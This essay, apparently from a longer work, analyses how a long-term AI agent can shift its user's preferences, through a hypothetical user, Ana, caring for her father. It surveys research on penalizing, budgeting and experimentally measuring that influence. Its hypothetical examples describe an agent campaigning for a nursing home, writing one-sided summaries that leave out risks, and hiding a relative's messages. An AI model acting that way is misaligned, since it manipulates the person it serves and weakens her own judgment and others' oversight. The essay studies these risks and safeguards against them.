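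Like Bob after a year of conspiracy content, Ana may ask for more of the same. The agent then records her answer with a new date and serves the new preference as faithfully as it served the old one. If developers also use her satisfaction at the review to score the agent, they reward it for any influence it had on her before the review.

A principal's answer helps show whether the agent changed her mind only if the agent's influence would make that answer more or less likely. Suppose a principal, Ana, would complain of pressure 20% of the time if the agent had changed her mind, and 2% of the time if it hadn't. If the initial estimate that the agent was responsible is 40%, a complaint would raise it to 87%, but the absence of one would lower it only to 35%.

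Ratings of real conversations fit this pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief were rated higher than average. Most of these users kept believing it and expressed no regret. Conversations in which users had acted against their values were rated much lower than average. People may notice a message that doesn't sound like them more easily than a belief they have made their own. But the researchers identified such actions partly by looking for regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

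Ana's reasons for a preference can reveal more than her endorsement of it. If she now prefers a nursing home because "people don't fall there", and the agent's summary from last spring left out falls in nursing homes, someone can find the summary and correct it. This works for things the agent told her, but it won't uncover the day center, because she can't mention an option she has never heard of.

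## Limiting and measuring the agent's influence

If Ana can't tell whether the agent changed her mind, developers can't rely on her answers to limit its influence. They have to limit it when they train the agent, or measure it by comparing people who have the agent's help with people who don't. Most of the limits researchers have proposed depend on an estimate of what Ana would have come to want without the agent.

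### Penalizing estimated shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers estimate a recommender's effect on its users before they release it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier systems showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model on these records to infer each person's changing preferences and predict her next choice.
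3. Let the planned recommender interact with simulated people from this model, and see how their preferences develop.
4. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are developments that the developer trusts not to be especially harmful.

The paper uses two safe shifts. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if a recommender picked items at random, which the paper treats as an approximation of having no recommender. The penalized system maximizes

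score by current preferences + score by initial preferences + score by preferences under random recommendations

Suppose one set of hotel bookings scores 8 by the tastes Ana has developed with her agent, but 3 by each of the other two standards, for a total of 14. A second set scores 6 by each of the three, for a total of 18. The penalized agent books the second set, although Ana would now enjoy the first more. If a set scored 8 by each standard, the agent would lose nothing, even if her tastes had changed in ways that did not affect those scores.

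Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who were easier to satisfy if their preferences moved to certain regions. These are the average totals for systems that planned ahead:

| Standard | Ordinary training | Penalized training |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

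The penalty lowered the score based on current preferences by 30%, and that is the score that matters to a business that wants engaged users. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized system was trained to maximize that sum.

A developer has no access to users' true preferences, so a more useful result comes from the test in which the researchers trained and judged the systems with their learned model of the users. The ordinary system's estimated score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The penalized system's estimated score was 15.15, and its true score was 15.52. A developer relying on the estimates would have ranked the two systems correctly but thought the worse one was about twice as good as it was.

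The study involved no real users, and the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the system. Their method also needs a known rule that connects people's preferences to their choices. For Ana's agent, random behavior is a poor approximation of having no agent at all. Showing someone random videos does little harm, but assigning Ana's father a carer at random could harm him and wouldn't show what Ana "naturally" wants.

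### Ignoring gains that run through her preferences

Another way to limit influence is to remove the agent's reason to seek it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's preferences are one of their main examples. Their agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action, so it gains nothing by changing that part.

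In one test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores every action as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent scores its actions with the path clear and takes the short one.

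The same method would prevent the nursing home campaign described earlier, in which Ana rated six months of the agent's praise at 3 each and every later month at 7. Suppose that, without the campaign, she would have rated a month with her father in a nursing home at 2. A path-specific agent would expect 30 points (6 × 3 + 6 × 2) from the first year of the campaign and 60 (12 × 5) from leaving her alone. A longer horizon would widen the gap. But if Ana changed her mind after talking to her brother, the agent would use her new ratings.

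The agent needs to forecast how her preferences would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how such preferences usually change, or assuming they stay the same. In a simulated news service, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

The drift did not stop, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes an agent safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. Ana's fondness for one airline and her ignorance of the day center near her father's house are both unintended side effects, which an agent would have caused even without trying to influence her.

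When an effect builds up over several steps, experiments alone can't isolate the part that comes from changing Ana's preferences, so a developer needs a simulation or extra assumptions. Someone also has to decide which parts of her life count as delicate. If the list includes her view of nursing homes but omits how tired she is, the agent could still gain by wearing her out.

### Rules that compare the agent with inaction

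In their later paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues define three objectives that refer directly to what would happen if the agent did nothing. As before, θₜ is Ana's state of mind at step *t* and *R* is the score she gives a step. P₀ is a probability if the agent does nothing.

| Objective | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Maximizes the sum, over all steps and states of mind, of P₀(θₜ = θ) × *R*(θ, step *t*) |
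| Constrained | Maximizes Σ *R*(θₜ, step *t*), using only policies that leave her preferences as likely to take each possible course as under inaction |
| Unambiguous desirability | Uses only policies that every state of mind she could reach ranks at least as high as inaction, and picks one that no other such policy improves on for one state without making it worse for another |

The natural-shifts objective scores outcomes by the preferences Ana would have had without the agent. This allows her preferences to change, unlike holding her to her first-day views, but it can overrule the preferences she actually has. Suppose she had a 30% chance of dropping her conviction about home care by 53 without the agent. If she had kept it, she would score home care at 10 and a nursing home at 0. If she had dropped it, she would score them at 4 and 8. The agent then values home care at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3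 × 4, or 8.2, and a nursing home at 2.4, so it keeps her father at home even if the real Ana gave up the conviction a year ago.

The natural-shifts objective doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. The reader who lost her trust in a news app would still trust it if the app had done nothing. An app with this objective would therefore keep scoring each clickbait article at 8, as a trusting reader does, for a total of 80 over ten articles. The actual reader, disillusioned after the first, would give them a total of 35.

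The constrained objective rules out any influence on how likely the principal's preferences are to change. If Ana has a 30% chance of dropping her conviction without the agent, she must have a 30% chance with it. That would stop the agent from campaigning for nursing homes, but it might also stop it from hiring carers, since resting in the evenings could help her keep the conviction. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy under this constraint is to do nothing. The constraint can also miss some influence, because it applies only to probabilities. An agent that talked some principals out of their convictions and an equal number into keeping theirs could leave the overall chance at 30%.

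Unambiguous desirability allows influence if every version of the person would accept the result. Suppose these are the expected scores for four ways of handling her father's care:

| Policy | By Ana's preferences at 46 | By Ana's preferences at 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 4 | 4 |
| More hours from the carers | 8 | 5 |
| Carers and regular respite care | 6 | 6 |
| Nursing home | 0 | 8 |

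The agent may arrange more hours or respite care, because both versions of Ana prefer either of these to inaction. The rule doesn't determine which of the two to arrange. It excludes the nursing home, even if Ana is 53 and has asked for one after months of thought, because at 46 she would have ranked it below inaction.

The rule forbids an action if she would object to it in any state of mind she could reach, however unlikely or unreasonable. If some chain of events could lead her to object to paid carers on principle, the agent couldn't hire any. For Bob and Diana, whose numbers are identical, the rule permits neither the conspiracy content nor the nudge to exercise. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only policy the rule allows, and suggest that in such cases developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

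### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran consider influence natural and expect any persistent system to have some, so they would limit its size rather than eliminate it. At each step, they measure the distance between the preferences Ana is expected to have with the agent and those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy. The sum of these distances may not exceed a budget *B*, and no single distance may exceed a cap *δ*.

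Suppose her support for home care is measured from 0 to 10 once a month, with a budget of 10 and a cap of 0.5. If the agent lowers her support by 0.25 points in the first month and never influences her again, but the effect lasts, the distance is 0.25 every month and the budget runs out after 40 months. The total depends on both the size of an influence and how long it lasts, which seems right for a delegation of ten years.

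The cap works less well. Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline at each step. A shift of 0.5 points in one month would satisfy the cap, while a shift of 0.02 points a month would exceed it in the 26th month. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to how much the distance grows each month.

Both limits also compare averages, so if the agent made Ana equally likely to end up two points above or below the baseline, the expected distance could be zero. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the cap and the choice of baseline, and describe these as partly ethical decisions.

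Another of their limits is that factual errors in the beliefs behind Ana's preferences should not be expected to grow. This limit needs no forecast of her life without the agent. If the agent's summary did not mention falls in nursing homes, someone could take her estimates of the risk from before and after she read the summary and compare them with the published rate. This would catch misleading summaries, but not a change in her values that involved no false belief.

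### What "without the agent" means after five years

The baseline is easiest to imagine on the first day. By 51, Ana has a job she accepted because the agent gave her free evenings, and her father depends on carers it found. There are at least three ways to imagine her without it, and they can disagree even about the direction of its influence. Suppose she has a 50% chance of dropping her conviction by 53 with the agent:

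| Comparison | Her chance of dropping the conviction by 53 | The agent's apparent influence |
|---|---|---|
| She never delegated anything | 30% | +20 points |
| The agent stops working when she is 51 | 60% | −10 points |
| A human assistant did the same work | 45% | +5 points |

The figures are invented, but the disagreement is realistic. If the agent stopped at 51, she would have to manage her father's care on top of the new job, and exhaustion might change her mind sooner. The first comparison covers everything the agent has done, but it requires a forecast of how her life would have gone without the agent's influence over the past five years. The second starts from her actual situation, but it treats her dependence on the agent as normal.

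The baseline can also restart at every decision, as in Farquhar and colleagues' method. This keeps the forecasts short but can miss slow influence. If the agent moved Ana's view by 0.05 points a month, a comparison that restarted monthly would never show a gap of more than 0.05 points, even though her view would have moved 3 points after five years.

Unaided change isn't necessarily good, either. Without the agent, Ana might have become isolated and bitter, or a nursing home's sales staff might have persuaded her. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already heading toward harm, as with addiction. Intervening may then protect the person's agency, they add. They would choose the baseline to suit the context. For an AI tutor, the right comparison may be a human tutor, and for Ana's agent it may be a competent human care manager.

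Someone who favors inaction as the baseline can reply that the baseline is useful even if it isn't good, because it shows what the agent is responsible for. Whether the influence helped can be decided later. This is a reasonable case for measuring influence against the baseline, but a weaker one for training an agent to return people to it, because the agent would then have a reason to let Ana's life get worse in whatever way it would have without the agent's influence. Carroll and colleagues recognize that inaction is hard to define in practice, and think developers should be more cautious about influence where defining inaction is hardest.

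### Legitimate influence

Under the rules so far, the agent is judged mainly by where Ana's preferences end up. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that there are legitimate and illegitimate ways to change a person's values, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann proposes starting by asking how far a person directs the change in their own preferences, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. In one of Ammann's examples, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz and learns to love it by going to concerts. In another, a cult uses drugs and coercion to make a woman love jazz. A third person, who comes to love it because a recommender keeps showing him videos about it, falls somewhere between them.

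By this standard, Ana's talks with her brother are legitimate even if they overturn her oldest conviction. A strong enough penalty for any departure from her initial preferences would give the agent a reason to hide his messages, which would interfere with a legitimate change. For a similar reason, Carroll and colleagues warn against using that penalty alone.

The approaches differ most when the principal wants to be changed. In year four, Ana writes, "Help me stop feeling guilty about nursing homes." An agent under the constrained objective would have to refuse if its help would make any difference. Under unambiguous desirability, it would have to refuse if any version of herself that Ana could become would rank helping below doing nothing. An influence budget would allow some help but might run out halfway. Ammann's test would probably allow it, because Ana chose the change and can stop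 it.

People hire therapists and teachers for this, and an agent that refused would be protecting her present feelings against her wishes. But the sessions can remove her reason to stop them. Three months in, she may still be able to end them but no longer want to, because they have worked. Her request may also have come from a bad week or from the agent's one-sided summaries. And if home care requires more phone calls than a nursing home, the agent may benefit from the change she has asked for.

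A sensible response is to agree on the terms before starting. Ana would write down what she wants to change, which methods the agent may use, and when the sessions end. Halfway through, her brother or a counselor would talk to her without the agent present. Her original reason for keeping her father at home would stay in the record in her own words, so she could reread it before moving him.

Some worthwhile changes can't be stopped halfway. A person can't try parenthood for a month, and someone may be wise to commit to a course she expects to want to abandon. Ammann accepts that a test based on how preferences change will exclude some good changes, because she expects worse results without one. Her test also requires judging how free a person was, which is hard to do from a record of preferences.

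### Measuring influence by experiment

A randomized experiment can provide an observed baseline, so nobody has to imagine one. Suppose Ana and the agent list 40 small recurring matters, such as hotels, groceries and birthday gifts. For each one, the agent records which option it would choose, and Ana rates that option from 1 to 7. A computer then randomly picks 20 matters for the agent to handle, and Ana handles the other 20 without its help. After a year, she rates the same 40 options again.

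The agent's estimated influence is the average change in the 20 ratings for matters it handled, minus the average change in the other 20. The difference will be positive if the agent makes Ana like what it chooses. The comparison uses the agent's preferred options because influence toward many different options might otherwise cancel out.

Ratings also change for other reasons. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the smallest difference the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

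2.8 × 1.2 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 1.1 points

This is a large shift on a seven-point scale, so the agent could influence Ana a good deal without her data showing it. She would need about 500 matters instead of 40 to detect a difference of 0.3 points from her data alone.

Pooling the results of 1,000 people divides the smallest detectable difference by √1,000, to about 0.03 points. An average shift that small can still matter, because the agent could have moved 10 of the people by 3 points each and left everyone else alone. The experiment might detect the average shift, but it couldn't identify the 10 people affected.

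These figures assume that each change is independent of the others and that the agent's effect is the same for everyone. Some matters belong together, so the computer may have to assign them in groups. If it assigns groups of five, and changes within a group correlate at 0.5, the detectable difference rises to about 1.8 points for one person and 0.06 for 1,000 people. The difference for 1,000 people also rises to about 0.06 if the matters are independent but the agent's true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

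The experiment also requires that the agent's work on one matter not affect Ana's tastes in the others. If its choice of hotels changes what she expects from airlines, its influence reaches both halves of the experiment, and comparing them understates that influence. The experiment doesn't cover her father's care, because he has only one home and nobody should choose it at random.

Ana therefore can't measure the agent's influence on her by herself, and neither can the agent. The developer can, because it has enough users and controls what the agent does for each of them. A regulator or a group of researchers could do the same with the developer's cooperation, or with about a thousand volunteers. Since the developer may profit from the influence it finds, it should publish its plan before the experiment starts and give outsiders the ratings and the random assignments.

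### What developers' published rules cover

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should treat people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in Claude's training. It says Claude should change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, not manipulate them by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. It also says Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as what she wants now, without lecturing her.

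The constitution distinguishes reliance that a person would endorse on reflection from reliance that isn't in her interest. By that standard, Ana might accept forgetting how to search for fares, but not losing the ability to judge whether her father is well. However, the agent may have influenced which losses she would accept.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Under it, models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance, or steer users toward an agenda of the model's own, including through selective emphasis. The rule on selective emphasis would cover a summary that left out falls in nursing homes. For teenagers, OpenAI has added a rule to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, according to Techyes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*.

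Both companies prohibit manipulation, but side effects such as Ana's airline habit don't involve manipulation. Neither company's rules include a limit, like Kanwal and Tran's budget, on how far a model may shift a user's preferences over time.

A developer also has to train a model to follow its published rules, and Lawfare notes how difficult that is in situations the developer did not foresee. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which covers an earlier edition, describes a set of challenging prompts that test how well models follow each principle. Such prompts can reveal whether a model flatters a user or hides a fact from her. To find out whether the model has changed what users want, OpenAI would have to question the same users again months or years later and compare them with people the model had not been helping.
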